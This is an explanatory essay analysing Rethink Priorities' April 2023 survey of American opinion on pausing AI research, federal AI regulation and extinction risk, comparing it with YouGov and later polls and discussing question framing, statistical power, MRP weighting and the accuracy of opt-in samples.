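# Rethink Priorities' April 2023 survey of US opinion on pausing AI, regulating it and the risk of extinction

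## The YouGov polls that prompted the survey

In April 2023 the US think tank Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults about pausing some AI research, regulating AI through a federal agency, and the chance that AI would wipe out humanity. In *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, Elsey and Moss (2023) estimated from the answers that 51% of adults would support a pause and 25% would oppose one, 70% wanted a federal regulator, and 9% thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years. Much of the questionnaire reworked questions that the polling company YouGov had asked days earlier, because Elsey and Moss wanted to see whether different wording would change the answers.

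### The open letter

YouGov was following news of an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. Its signatories asked all AI labs to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest language model, which had come out that month. They wanted the labs to spend the time writing shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. They wanted governments to impose a pause if the labs could not arrange one quickly.

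The signatories wrote that they did not mean "a pause on AI development in general", and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, repeated the point on 31 March in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Products that had already been released could stay on the market.

Early coverage put the number of signatories at more than 1,000 "technology leaders and researchers", as in the news report excerpted in Editor & Publisher's *Elon Musk and others call for pause on AI*. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023) reported that the number had passed 1,800 by 31 March.

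The pause also had many opponents by then. In *The Sky Is Not Falling*, Daniel Castro argued that the signatories had no evidence of an unprecedented danger and that a pause would give China an advantage. Castro directs the Center for Data Innovation, which belongs to an industry-funded foundation. Axios was already quoting his statement on 30 March in *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023).

Fortune's *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (2023) reports a different complaint. The linguist Emily Bender, whose paper on language models is the first reference in the letter, agreed with some of the letter's proposals but accused the signatories of "unhinged A.I. hype" that helps companies sell their products. She wanted policymakers to look at how people use the technology to concentrate power. So some of the letter's critics thought AI was safer than the signatories feared, while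 others thought the signatories were worrying about the wrong thing.

### The first poll

On 3 April, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults whether they would support or oppose "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". Before asking, it told them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had recently signed a letter asking researchers to stop developing certain large AI systems for at least six months worldwide, out of fear of "profound risks to society and humanity". Of those who answered, 69% supported a pause (41% strongly and 28% somewhat), 13% opposed it (4% strongly and 9% somewhat), and 18% were not sure. YouGov offered no neutral option, so people who leaned neither way had to pick a side or say they were not sure.

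With more than 20,000 respondents, the 69% has a sampling error of well under one percentage point. Readers pointed out online at the time that YouGov's question cited over a thousand leaders in favour of a pause, along with their reasons, and nobody against it. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a running catalogue of such polls, also cautions that the 69% comes from respondents who had read a pro-pause message before answering.

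This objection concerns framing, the wording and background information that a question gives before asking for an answer. Framing can change answers by informing people, and someone who had never heard of the letter might reasonably take a thousand signatures as evidence. It can also produce a demand effect, in which people change their answers because the question hints at which one is expected. A respondent who reads about a thousand worried experts and is then asked "support or oppose?" may simply go along. A single poll with one wording cannot distinguish between these effects or show whether either occurred.

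YouGov's question was also less specific than the letter. The signatories wanted to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. YouGov asked about "some kinds of AI development", which could bring to mind a chatbot, a driverless car or a weapon, depending on the reader. It also left open whether labs would stop by choice or governments would make them. The 69% therefore measures sympathy for some sort of pause, and only loosely measures support for the one the signatories wanted.

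### Three wordings, assigned at random

YouGov responded to the criticism with a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens, run from 7 to 11 April. The most useful change was that YouGov randomly assigned each respondent to one of three versions of the pause question. One group saw the question with no mention of a letter. Another saw the original wording from 3 April. The third saw the original wording plus a sentence saying that critics believed the letter overstated the risks and threatened research with large social and economic benefits.

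The table shows the results alongside those from the first poll and from YouGov's *Views on AI* (2023), which repeated the bare question in June.

| Dates (2023) | People asked | Background given before the question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April | 20,810 adults | The letter and its signatories' fears | 69% | 13% |
| 7–11 April | about 333 citizens | None | 57% | 22% |
| 7–11 April | about 333 citizens | The letter and its signatories' fears | 61% | 19% |
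| 7–11 April | about 333 citizens | The letter, plus its critics | 60% | 20% |
| 1–5 June | 2,000 citizens | None | 56% | 20% |

YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect, "at least for the wording tested".

Other accounts of the April experiment give slightly different numbers. Elsey and Moss quote a range of 58% to 61% in support and 19% to 23% opposed, with 60% in support and 21% opposed for the version that cited critics. AI Impacts lists 58% and 23%. Each discrepancy is one point, probably because one person added rounded percentages ("strongly" plus "somewhat") and another rounded after adding.

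YouGov's respondents are an opt-in sample, meaning they signed up to take surveys rather than being drawn at random from the population. To compensate, YouGov drew a random sample from the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and matched it with similar members of its own panel. It then weighted the answers by characteristics such as age, education and past vote. These steps correct only for the traits YouGov measured. If people who join survey panels differ in some other way that bears on AI, such as being more at home online, the 57% or the 61% could be off by an amount that the margin of error doesn't account for. The comparison between the wordings is more reliable, since random assignment makes the groups similar.

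### Problems with the comparison

The version with critics was not evenly balanced, because it set more than 1,000 technology leaders against an unknown number of unnamed critics. YouGov took the critics' argument from Castro's statement alone and left out objections like Bender's. Respondents inclined to follow the experts would still have had good reason to say "support". The experiment tested whether a sentence of disagreement changes people's answers, which is a weaker test than giving both camps equal standing.

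In its first poll, YouGov asked about a pause before asking about human extinction, and critics worried that the pause question had influenced answers to the extinction question. YouGov reversed the order in the second poll. This protected the extinction question, but it meant that all 1,000 respondents had answered questions about the end of humanity, with AI listed as a possible cause, before they reached the pause question. Even the "no context" group had therefore been thinking about catastrophe for several minutes. If that raised support for a pause, it may have done so most among people who would not otherwise have heard of any danger, narrowing the gap between the versions of the question. YouGov's data cannot show whether this happened, because nobody in the second poll answered the pause question first.

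The drop between the two polls is more puzzling. Support for the same wording fell from 69% on 3 April to 61% a few days later. The margin of error on the 61% is about 5 points, or 6 with weighting, so the 8-point fall is probably real. YouGov notes that the first poll came shortly after the letter's release, and fading news coverage is a plausible cause. The second poll also covered only citizens, although the two populations overlap heavily. The new question order should, if anything, have raised support. The second sample doesn't seem to have been less worried about AI by chance, since the share worried about extinction from AI hardly changed.

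Whatever its cause, the drop matters for judging the original objection. Support was 69% in the first poll and 57% on the bare question, but 8 of those 12 points were lost with the leading preamble still in place. Only the remaining 4 separate people who read about the letter from people who did not, under otherwise equal conditions. The June poll points the same way, since 2,000 new respondents gave the bare question almost exactly the April result, though here too a question about extinction came just before it in YouGov's published list. So a majority of respondents on YouGov's panel, close to six in ten, supported a pause that spring even when the question did not mention the thousand signatures.

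### How large an effect the experiment could detect

The experiment was too small to show whether the 4-point difference reflected a small effect, a larger one or none. Splitting 1,000 people three ways leaves about 333 per wording. The standard error of a percentage, which measures how far it typically differs from the true value by chance, is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of people. With p at 0.6 and n at 333, it is 2.7 points.

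The difference between two groups is subject to sampling error from both, so its standard error is the square root of two times that of a single group, which comes to 3.8 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 7.4 points.

Weighting widens the margin of error further, because counting some people's answers more than others' makes a sample less precise, as if it had fewer people. YouGov's *Emerging Technology* (2023), another poll of 1,000 adult citizens from later in April, has a margin of 3.4 points, compared with 3.1 for a simple random sample of that size. The June poll's weights vary somewhat more and increase its margin by nearly a fifth. With either correction, the margin for a difference between two wordings in the April experiment is 8 to 9 points.

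If the margin of error is 8 points, the measured 4-point rise in support from mentioning the letter is compatible with anything from a 4-point fall to a 12-point rise. Adding the critics lowered support by 1 point, which is compatible with anything from a 9-point fall to a 7-point rise. "Little effect" is the best guess from these figures, but "no effect large enough to detect" would have been more careful.

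If mentioning the letter really does raise support by 5 points, an experiment of this size would produce a statistically significant difference only about one time in four or five. The true effect would have to be around 12 points for a four-in-five chance of detection. To detect a 5-point effect that reliably, YouGov would have needed at least 1,500 people for each wording.

YouGov had 20,810 respondents on 3 April. If it had split them among the three versions, each group would have had nearly 7,000 people, and the margin of error on a difference between groups would have been under 2 points.

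The experiment rules out the strongest form of the complaint, that the preamble created the majority. An effect of 20 points would have been clear, and supporters still outnumbered opponents by more than two to one without the preamble. Smaller effects remain possible, and they matter for the comparison with Rethink Priorities, which found 51% support, 9 points below the 60% YouGov got when it cited both sides. If wording alone caused a 9-point gap, an experiment the size of YouGov's would fail to detect it about two times in five.

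## How the survey was run and turned into national estimates

YouGov's polls and Rethink Priorities' survey used different wording, drew on different pools of respondents and adjusted the answers by different methods. The differences in respondents and adjustment methods could each explain part of the 9-point gap.

### Who ran the survey and who paid

Jamie Elsey and David Moss wrote the report, and Elsey did the analysis. They developed the questions with a colleague, Will McAuliffe. Rethink Priorities, which funded the work, describes itself as independent and non-partisan. It takes no money from candidates or party committees and does no polling for them.

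In *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), AI Impacts describes one pollster as a pro-caution advocacy group and adds that Rethink Priorities and two others "may have agendas too". An organisation with no party ties can still want governments to act on AI. Elsey and Moss themselves hoped that the estimates would inform "advocacy efforts regarding AI risk mitigation".

An agenda could affect the questions or the choice of results to publicise, but the questions show little sign of one. Elsey and Moss toned down YouGov's description of the open letter, which would tend to lower support for a pause. They also published findings that a campaigner might have left out, such as the 72% who worry about AI little or not at all. The publicity was more selective, with a press release titled *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation*.

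### The respondents

Elsey and Moss recruited through Prolific, an online platform whose members take part in studies for money. Any member registered as an adult living in the US could join. The survey was in English, took about five minutes and paid £0.75 (about $0.93), or roughly £9 an hour. Elsey and Moss set no quotas and did all the balancing in the analysis, although Prolific offers a "representative sample" option that matches respondents to the national population on age, sex and either ethnicity or political affiliation.

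Prolific members saw only the description "A survey about current attitudes" before they entered. Hiding the topic makes it less likely that people took part because AI excited or frightened them, though it does not affect who belongs to Prolific.

Of 2,523 respondents, 2,444 consented, finished and passed two attention checks, one near the start and one near the end. The other 79, or 3%, were removed. That is a low rate by the standards of the pollster Gary Langer, whose *Opt-in Online Research* (2026) puts the usual figure elsewhere at 15% or more. Perhaps Prolific's members are unusually careful, or perhaps two checks were too few to catch every careless respondent.

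Langer also cites two 2026 estimates of the share of Prolific responses generated by AI, 4.4% and 6%. The rate was probably lower in April 2023, when ChatGPT was less than five months old. A few per cent of careless or automated answers would barely change the 51% support for a pause, but they matter more for small percentages. For example, the survey estimated that 9% thought extinction within ten years was at least moderately likely. If 4% of respondents had decided by coin toss whether to give that answer, they would account for about 2 of those 9 percentage points.

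The survey was probably run on 14 April 2023. Elsey and Moss give that date throughout the PDF, including in the formal disclosures. Rethink Priorities also posted the report on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk. That version gives 14 April in the summary but 21 April in the methods section. On either date, the survey took place within ten days of the end of YouGov's second poll.

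### Weighting groups by their true size

Elsey and Moss used multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) to estimate the opinions of US adults from the answers of 2,444 Prolific members. This method models answers by demographic group, then weights each group by its share of the population.

Take an invented survey in which younger people are overrepresented and less keen on a pause:

| Invented example | Share of sample | Share of population | Support for a pause |
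|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 | 70% | 45% | 45% |
| 45 and over | 30% | 55% | 60% |

The raw result is 0.70 × 45% + 0.30 × 60% = 49.5%. Poststratification keeps the two support figures but replaces the sample shares with the population shares, which gives 0.45 × 45% + 0.55 × 60% = 53.25%. This changes the estimate from a narrow minority to a majority without changing anyone's answer.

The general formula is

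θ = Σ N_j θ_j / Σ N_j

where j runs over the groups, or cells, θ_j is the estimated share of cell j that gives a certain answer, and N_j is the number of adults in that cell.

Elsey and Moss divided the population into cells, each combining a state with an age bracket, education level, household income, sex, race and political party. The population counts come from the Census Bureau's 2020 American Community Survey, which has no question on party. Elsey and Moss therefore fitted a second model to the 2020 Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey run from Harvard, and used it to estimate how many people in each census cell were Democrats, Republicans or neither. This means the party counts are estimates, and they are about three years older than the survey.

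### Estimating the small groups

The formula requires a figure for every cell, but 2,444 respondents are too few to fill them all. Fifty states and Washington DC, two sexes, three party groups and, say, four age brackets and four levels of education make 4,896 cells, even before adding race or income. At least half would be empty, and most of the rest would hold one or two people.

The multilevel regression solves this by estimating the effect of each trait across the whole sample, then adding the effects up. For a yes-or-no answer, a model with Elsey and Moss's predictors would look like this:

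Pr(support) = logit⁻¹(baseline + b × state's 2020 Republican vote share + effects of state, region, age, education, income, sex, race and party + effects of sex × race and education × age)

The function logit⁻¹ turns any number into a probability. The last two terms are interactions, which let the gap between men and women differ by race and the effect of education differ by age. A cell with no respondents still gets an estimate, because the sample contains people from the same state, others in the same age bracket, and so on.

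The regression is "multilevel" because it assumes that the effects within each trait, such as the effects of the different states, follow a bell curve around zero, and it estimates the width of that curve from the data. The model therefore pulls the estimate for a small group towards the average of similar groups, more strongly the fewer respondents that group has. This is called partial pooling.

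Suppose the invented survey includes four older people from Wyoming, and all four support a pause. Their answers alone would put support among older people in Wyoming at 100%. Suppose also that support among older people averages 60% across all states, and that true support varies between states with a standard deviation of 10 points. A simplified version of partial pooling gives a state's own result the weight n/(n + k), where n is the state's number of respondents and k is the variance of a single answer divided by the variance between states. Here k is 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.1², or 24.

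Wyoming's four respondents get a weight of 4/28, or one seventh, so the estimate moves one seventh of the way from 60% to 100%, to about 66%. If California has 76 older respondents, 70% of whom support a pause, their weight is 0.76 and the estimate is 67.6%, close to their 70%. A state with no older respondents gets 60%. The full model makes this adjustment for all the traits at once.

If a state has only four respondents, partial pooling keeps its estimate from depending on those four alone. It also makes a small group with truly unusual views look more ordinary than it is, so the differences between small groups in the report are more likely to be too small than too large.

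### The intervals around the estimates

Elsey and Moss fitted the model with Bayesian methods, which give a range of plausible sets of effects, each with a probability, instead of one best set. Applying the weighting step to that range gives a distribution for each national figure. The report shows the distribution's mean and its 95% highest density interval, the narrowest range that holds 95% of the probability. For a figure near zero, like the 4% who picked AI as the most likely cause of extinction, the true value could be further above the estimate than below it, so the interval need not be symmetrical. Elsey and Moss therefore give each estimate its own interval instead of one margin of error for the survey.

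A simple random sample of 2,444 people would have a margin of error of about 2 points on a figure near 50%. The intervals express a similar kind of uncertainty, plus some from the modelling. Like YouGov's margins of error, they leave out any bias that the adjustment misses. Langer quotes AAPOR, the professional body for US pollsters, as calling a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample "misleading". AAPOR's code allows other measures of precision if researchers describe the model in detail and explain how they validated its assumptions. Elsey and Moss list their predictors and data sources, and their main attempt at validation is a check on internet use.

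### What "representative" means here

Elsey and Moss describe their estimates as "poststratified to be representative of the US population", meaning that they adjusted the answers to match the population on the traits in the model. The sample was opt-in, like YouGov's, so nobody knows how likely any given adult was to be included. When researchers draw a random sample, they know each person's chance of selection, as Raynes and Marlar (2026) point out for the polling company Gallup in *Monitoring Data Quality in Probability-Based Internet Panels*.

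Instead of relying on a random draw, MRP assumes that within each cell, the people who answered resemble those who did not. For example, it assumes that a 50-year-old Republican woman with a degree in Ohio who takes surveys on Prolific thinks about AI much as similar women who don't take them. Reweighting the cells cannot correct for differences between these two groups.

Suppose, for example, that technology enthusiasts make up 80% of respondents but only 50% of the population in every cell, and that 40% of them support a pause, compared with 60% of everyone else. The estimate for each cell would be 44% support, when the true figure is 50%. The national estimate would also be 44%, however accurate the census table is. Adding enthusiasm for technology to the model would fix this only if the researchers had measured it and knew how common it was in each cell of the population.

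The two papers that Elsey and Moss cite for MRP show that it can work very well under good conditions. For *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls* (2015), Wang, Rothschild and colleagues polled 345,858 Xbox users before the 2012 presidential election. Men made up 93% of the sample, compared with 47% of voters. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost. After adjustment, the estimate on the eve of the election was within 0.6 percentage points of the result. Even for women aged 65 and over, a group unlikely to use an Xbox, the estimate was within a percentage point of the exit poll.

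They had about 140 times as many respondents as Elsey and Moss, though, and they knew each person's party, ideology and 2008 vote. Those traits predict a vote very well. No comparable predictors exist for opinion on an AI pause, on which Elsey and Moss found no clear difference between the parties. An election result also shows within days whether an estimate was right, and no such test is available for the 51% estimate.

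Park, Gelman and Bafumi (2004), in *Bayesian Multilevel Estimation with Poststratification*, tested a different use of the method, estimating state results from national polls in the 1988 and 1992 elections. Their estimates were more accurate than those from the models then common in political science. This supports using MRP to produce estimates for small groups from a national poll, but it is weaker evidence that MRP can correct a sample of volunteers.

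### The check on internet use

Elsey and Moss asked respondents how often they used the internet, to check whether an overly online sample had skewed the results. They could not put the answers into the MRP model, so they built a separate set of ordinary survey weights that included internet use, which gave nearly the same figures. In further regressions, people who went online less often tended, if anything, to be more concerned about AI, so the survey is more likely to understate public concern than to overstate it.

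The survey missed people who never go online. Elsey and Moss put them at 7% of adults, a figure from Pew Research Center's *7% of Americans don't use the internet. Who are they?*, which reports a telephone survey from early 2021. The group's small size limits the error from leaving it out. If support for a pause in this group differed by 50 points from everyone else's, including it would move the national figure by 0.07 × 50, or 3.5 points. Pew Research Center's *Americans' Use of Internet, Broadband in 2026* (2026) puts the offline share in 2023 at about 5%, which would reduce the shift to 2.5 points. The error could be larger for people aged 65 and over, because about 12% of them were offline in 2023. The same 50-point difference would move their figure by 6 points.

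This calculation covers only people who are offline. The great majority of adults use the internet but don't take surveys on Prolific, and the calculation gives no useful limit for them. Weighting by internet use doesn't account for them either, because even the least frequent users in the sample were online enough to take paid surveys.

### How accurate opt-in samples have been

Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared six online surveys of US adults in 2023, three from randomly recruited panels and three from opt-in sources. It checked each survey against 28 benchmarks, facts about the population with known values, and averaged the distance between the estimates and the true figures. The average error of the opt-in samples was twice that of the randomly recruited panels.

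More recent work from Germany supports this. In *Comparing the Accuracy of Univariate, Bivariate, and Multivariate Estimates* (2025), Rohr, Silber and Felderer compared eight surveys and found that opt-in samples were clearly less accurate on single percentages and averages, and that adjustment helped only somewhat. The gap was smaller for relationships between variables, so the 2023 survey's finding that people who expect harm from AI are more likely to back a pause is probably more reliable than the 51% figure itself.

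The closest test of Elsey and Moss's sample came from the Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to AI. For *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) gave the same questionnaire in late 2024 to 1,510 Americans on Prolific and to 1,099 from panels run by the polling company Ipsos and others. The two groups' answers differed significantly on 82% of the items. The Prolific respondents were more familiar with AI, and 64% had talked with a robot or an AI, compared with 29% of the Ipsos sample. They also saw less risk in AI, and 57% supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 66% of the Ipsos sample.

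Adults who had not finished high school made up only 0.7% of Prolific's sample, compared with 8% of US adults. At that rate, Elsey and Moss would have had about 17 such respondents to represent the 8%.

Adjusting for demographics would not have closed the gap in attitudes. Pauketat and colleagues found that the traits they measured, including age, income, politics and experience with AI, should have made Prolific's members perceive slightly more threat than the Ipsos sample did. They perceived less, so unmeasured differences must have more than offset the effect of those traits.

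The Ipsos sample is an imperfect benchmark because it also came from online panels, with quotas instead of a random draw. The comparison also took place 20 months after Elsey and Moss's survey, and its questions were mostly about sentient AI. But the lower concern on Prolific fits with what Elsey and Moss saw among their infrequent internet users. If Prolific's members were also less concerned about AI in April 2023, the 51% is somewhat too low, and part of the gap between it and YouGov's 60% comes from who answered, not from how Elsey and Moss worded the question.

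## Support for a pause and for regulation, and the effect of wording

Elsey and Moss kept most of YouGov's pause question but changed the background information. To reduce demand effects, they told respondents that "some" technology leaders had signed the open letter, instead of YouGov's "more than 1,000". They also added a short statement of the opposing view, attributed to other technology leaders. Respondents could say they were neutral, an option YouGov had not offered.

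Rethink Priorities estimated from the survey that 51% of US adults would support a pause on certain kinds of AI research and 25% would oppose it, while 20% were neutral and 4% did not know. Supporters outnumbered opponents by about two to one, but it is less certain that they were a majority, since sampling error alone is about 2 points either way.

### Who supported a pause

Men were about 1.5 times as likely as women to oppose a pause. Since 25% opposed it nationally, this implies that roughly 30% of men and 20% of women did. The oldest age group was the most supportive.

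Women and older people were also more sceptical that AI would ever become more intelligent than humans. Many of them presumably wanted a pause for reasons other than the prospect of such AI, or saw little harm in waiting.

Elsey and Moss found no clear difference in support between Democrats, Republicans and independents, and support exceeded opposition in every subgroup they examined. Partial pooling makes the second result slightly more likely for small groups, because it pulls their estimates towards the overall average, where support is well ahead. It hardly affects groups as large as men or Republicans.

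### Was support robust to wording?

Elsey and Moss found less support than YouGov did. They wrote that support is "robust across different framings and surveys", and that their "somewhat more neutral framing" may explain the difference.

The claim of robustness holds for the direction of opinion, since supporters outnumbered opponents by at least two to one in every version of the question. But the size of the lead varied widely, from two to one in Elsey and Moss's survey to more than five to one in the first poll by YouGov (2023).

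Among respondents who took a side, support was lower in Elsey and Moss's survey than in YouGov's polls. Excluding everyone else makes the polls easier to compare, because they offered different ways of not choosing. Support is then 67% in Elsey and Moss's survey (51 / (51 + 25)), 72% to 76% for the three wordings in YouGov's second poll, and 84% in YouGov's first.

### Did neutral wording lower it?

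The closest match to Elsey and Moss's question is the version in YouGov's second poll that cited the letter's critics. Compared with that version, their survey found 9 points less support, 5 points more opposition and 4 points more people taking no side (24% against 20%). A neutral option should draw people away from both support and opposition, so it might explain why more people took no side, but it wouldn't explain the higher opposition.

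Presenting both sides does not obviously explain the difference either, since YouGov's two-sided version still got 60% support. But Elsey and Moss presented the sides more evenly than YouGov did. They described both as technology leaders and did not say how many people were on either side, which may have led respondents to take the opponents more seriously.

However, YouGov's bare question, which mentioned neither side, found 57% support. If balance explains all of the gap, then a balanced summary of the debate must produce less support than no summary. That is possible, because few people may think of an argument against a pause until they read one, but nobody tested it.

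Differences between the respondents explain the April 2023 gap at least as well as the wording does. In the Sentience Institute's comparison, Prolific's members were also 9 points less supportive of banning sentient AI than the Ipsos sample. A gap of this size can therefore appear with no change of wording, though this doesn't establish that the sample caused the gap in April 2023.

Elsey and Moss also weighted their answers differently from YouGov, whose respondents had just answered questions about human extinction. Elsey and Moss list the pause as their first topic, so they may have asked about it before mentioning extinction. The survey dates probably mattered less, since support on YouGov's bare question hardly changed between early April and June.

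Chance may also explain part of the 9-point gap, because YouGov's two-sided version had only about 333 respondents. The gap has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the real difference could be from 3 to 15 points.

Elsey and Moss could have isolated the effect of wording by randomly giving half of their respondents YouGov's question and the other half their own. With about 1,220 people in each half, the margin of error on the difference would have been about 4 points, small enough to detect a 9-point effect. Because nobody randomly assigned people to the two pollsters' questions, the data can't support a stronger claim than that the difference "may be explained by" wording.

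### Pseudo-opinions

Elsey and Moss called their results preliminary. They warned that, because the topic was complicated and probably new to most respondents, their questions might have drawn out "pseudo-opinions", answers that people give on the spot when they held no view beforehand. They had begun a qualitative study of how people think about these questions.

Their warning links to a 1980 article in Public Opinion Quarterly. George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area whether the government should repeal the "Public Affairs Act" of 1975. No such law existed, yet about a third of those asked gave an opinion. Far fewer gave one when the interviewer first asked whether they had an opinion.

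The proposal to pause AI was about three weeks old when Elsey and Moss asked about it. Only 4% answered "don't know", but that is weak evidence that the rest had thought about a pause. Someone with no view could also choose "neutral", or read the two short descriptions and pick whichever sounded more sensible.

Polls can produce similar results even when respondents have only pseudo-opinions, so the matching results from YouGov and Rethink Priorities don't show that people's views were firm. Suppose that nobody has a view, and that everyone who hears the question has a 60% chance of saying "support" and a 40% chance of saying "oppose". Every large poll will then find about 60% support. But if a pollster asked the same people again a month later, only about 52% (0.6² + 0.4²) would give the same answer.

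If 60% firmly supported a pause and 40% firmly opposed it, a single poll would look the same, but nearly everyone would give the same answer if asked again. Distinguishing firm opinions from changeable ones requires repeat interviews with the same people, and neither YouGov nor Elsey and Moss published any.

The answers were probably somewhere between random guesses and considered opinions. People who expected AI to do harm were more likely to support a pause, so the answers were not random, but someone who distrusts new technology may answer consistently without ever having considered a pause. YouGov also found that frequent users of AI tools were much less likely than other Americans to be unsure, more likely to oppose a pause, and at least as likely to support one. If familiarity has the same effect on everyone else, opinion would become more divided as people learn about AI, and the lead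 for a pause could grow or shrink.

### An agency like the FDA

Elsey and Moss also asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the approval of drugs and medical devices. They estimated that 70% of adults would say yes, 21% would say no and 9% would not know.

They took the idea from a Monmouth University poll of 805 adults in January 2023, which asked what Elsey and Moss call a very similar question and found 55% in favour and 41% opposed. Among people who took a side, support was 57% in Monmouth's poll and 77% in Elsey and Moss's. This 20-point difference is more than twice the 8-point difference between Elsey and Moss's result on the pause and the result from YouGov's two-sided version, even though the wording of the pause question had changed more. This is a good reason not to assume that a gap between two polls comes from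 their wording.

More people may have come to support regulation in the three months between the polls, when GPT-4 was released and the open letter was published, but later evidence fits this explanation poorly. The *AI Polling Memo* (2026) from Public Citizen, an advocacy group that favours regulation, cites an August 2023 poll in which 56% of voters supported a federal agency to regulate AI. That is close to Monmouth's figure and well below 70%, although the questions may have differed in important ways.

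The make-up of Prolific's membership doesn't easily explain the difference either. If its members worry less about AI than other Americans do, they should have supported regulation less than Monmouth's respondents did, but they supported it more. Whatever the cause, a range of 55% to 70% summarizes support for a federal agency in 2023 more fairly than the 70% alone.

Elsey and Moss also cite a Harris-MITRE poll of 2,050 adults from November 2022, in which 82% supported government regulation of AI. That question was more general, and people can favour regulation but still dislike the idea of a federal agency that approves products one by one.

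Democrats favoured the agency more than Republicans or independents did, whereas support for the pause did not differ by party. Elsey and Moss offer two possible reasons. Respondents may have imagined that AI companies would pause voluntarily, without government involvement, or some may have wanted regulation of some kind but disliked the FDA model.

AI Impacts concluded from the 2023 surveys that Democrats and Republicans supported regulation to a similar degree. This makes the FDA comparison a plausible cause of the party gap, but it doesn't rule out the other explanation, which concerns what people pictured when they read "pause". Elsey and Moss did not ask respondents what they pictured.

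### Later polls on a pause

Another 2023 poll came closer to testing whether government involvement matters. AI Impacts lists a question about "a legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research" that YouGov asked for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that AI Impacts calls pro-caution. Support was 49% and opposition 25%, almost the same as in Elsey and Moss's survey. Legal enforcement seems to have put few people off overall, but these totals don't show how Republicans felt about it.

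In summer 2025 the polling company Verasight asked 1,509 adults about a pause, lasting until regulation becomes stricter, on AI that can "outperform humans at most tasks". *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (Verasight, 2025) reports that 67% were in favour, 16% were opposed and 17% were not sure. In the most recent poll about a pause, from September 2026, Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The progressive news site Common Dreams reported that 68% supported the bill and 25% opposed it.

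The table compares these polls with Elsey and Moss's survey and with YouGov's bare question from June 2023.

| Date | What respondents considered | Support | Oppose | Support among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | A pause on certain kinds of AI research, with both sides described | 51% | 25% | 67% |
| June 2023 | A six-month pause on some kinds of AI development | 56% | 20% | 74% |
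| 2023 | A legally enforced pause on advanced AI research | 49% | 25% | 66% |
| July–August 2025 | A pause on AI that outperforms humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations exist | 67% | 16% | 80% |
| September 2026 | A pause on advanced AI until a regulator sets rules, plus a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% | 25% | 73% |

The questions changed too much for the rise from 51% to 67% or 68% to show that support grew. Verasight told respondents that "some experts" had proposed a pause and mentioned no opponents, much as YouGov had done in its first poll, which found 69% support. Verasight also tied the pause to regulation, which was already more popular than a pause in 2023. And it asked about machines that do better than people at most tasks, which may alarm respondents more than "certain kinds of AI research" does.

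The 2026 question combined two policies. The office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, says the bill would permanently ban developing and deploying superintelligent AI and would pause advanced AI until a federal regulator has established safety rules. Respondents who wanted only one of these had to accept or reject both. Opposition was 25%, the same as in Elsey and Moss's survey, but 7% took no side, compared with 24% in theirs. Some of that difference may reflect three more years of news about AI, and some probably comes from the answer options and from asking likely voters, who tend to follow politics.

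The bill was supported by 72% of Democrats, 70% of independent and third-party voters and 63% of Republicans. The 9-point gap between Democrats and Republicans fits Elsey and Moss's suggestion that the parties agreed in 2023 because many people pictured a voluntary pause. However, both of the bill's sponsors are on the left, and respondents who knew that may have judged the bill by its sponsors.

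AI Impacts also lists a 2023 YouGov result that doesn't fit with the others. In that poll, 80% supported a six-month pause and 19% opposed it, with almost nobody undecided. Support was 24 points higher than in June, on what appears to be the same question. The gap probably reflects a difference in who answered, or in which answers they could choose, rather than a sudden change of mind.

### Slowing down, and choosing between policies

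Far more pollsters have asked about the speed of AI development than about a pause, and their results depend heavily on the answers offered. In a 2023 poll by the polling company Public First that included a middle option, 33% of respondents wanted to slow AI down, 11% wanted to accelerate it and 39% wanted to continue at around the same pace, according to AI Impacts. When the AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between slowing down and developing AI more quickly, 72% chose to slow down. The two polls had different respondents, but that alone probably doesn't explain the 39-point difference. Many people who don't want to slow AI down may still prefer that to speeding it up.

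By October 2026 a majority chose the cautious answer even when a middle option was available. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. Thinking that AI is developing too fast does not amount to supporting a particular policy. Americans want to slow development but not stop it, according to the headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which covers a September poll.

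A yes-or-no question about a pause also doesn't show what people would choose if they had other options. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) covers a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters. Given a choice between mandatory standards and an outright ban, 66% chose the standards and 21% the ban. In the same poll, support for a ban on building a local data centre was 57% when the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, and 38% when the alternative came with mandatory safeguards.

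That 19-point drop is twice the gap between Elsey and Moss's result and YouGov's, and only the alternative offered had changed. These figures concern an outright ban rather than a six-month pause, so they are little help in estimating support for a pause. But Elsey and Moss gave their respondents no alternative either. Some of the 51% may have wanted a pause only because the survey offered no other way to restrain AI companies.

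### Later polls on regulation

Several pollsters found high support for more regulation in 2026. Of the 1,099 adult citizens YouGov (2026) surveyed in late March and early April, 48% said AI should be regulated "much more" and 27% said "somewhat more", while 9% wanted no change and 4% wanted less.

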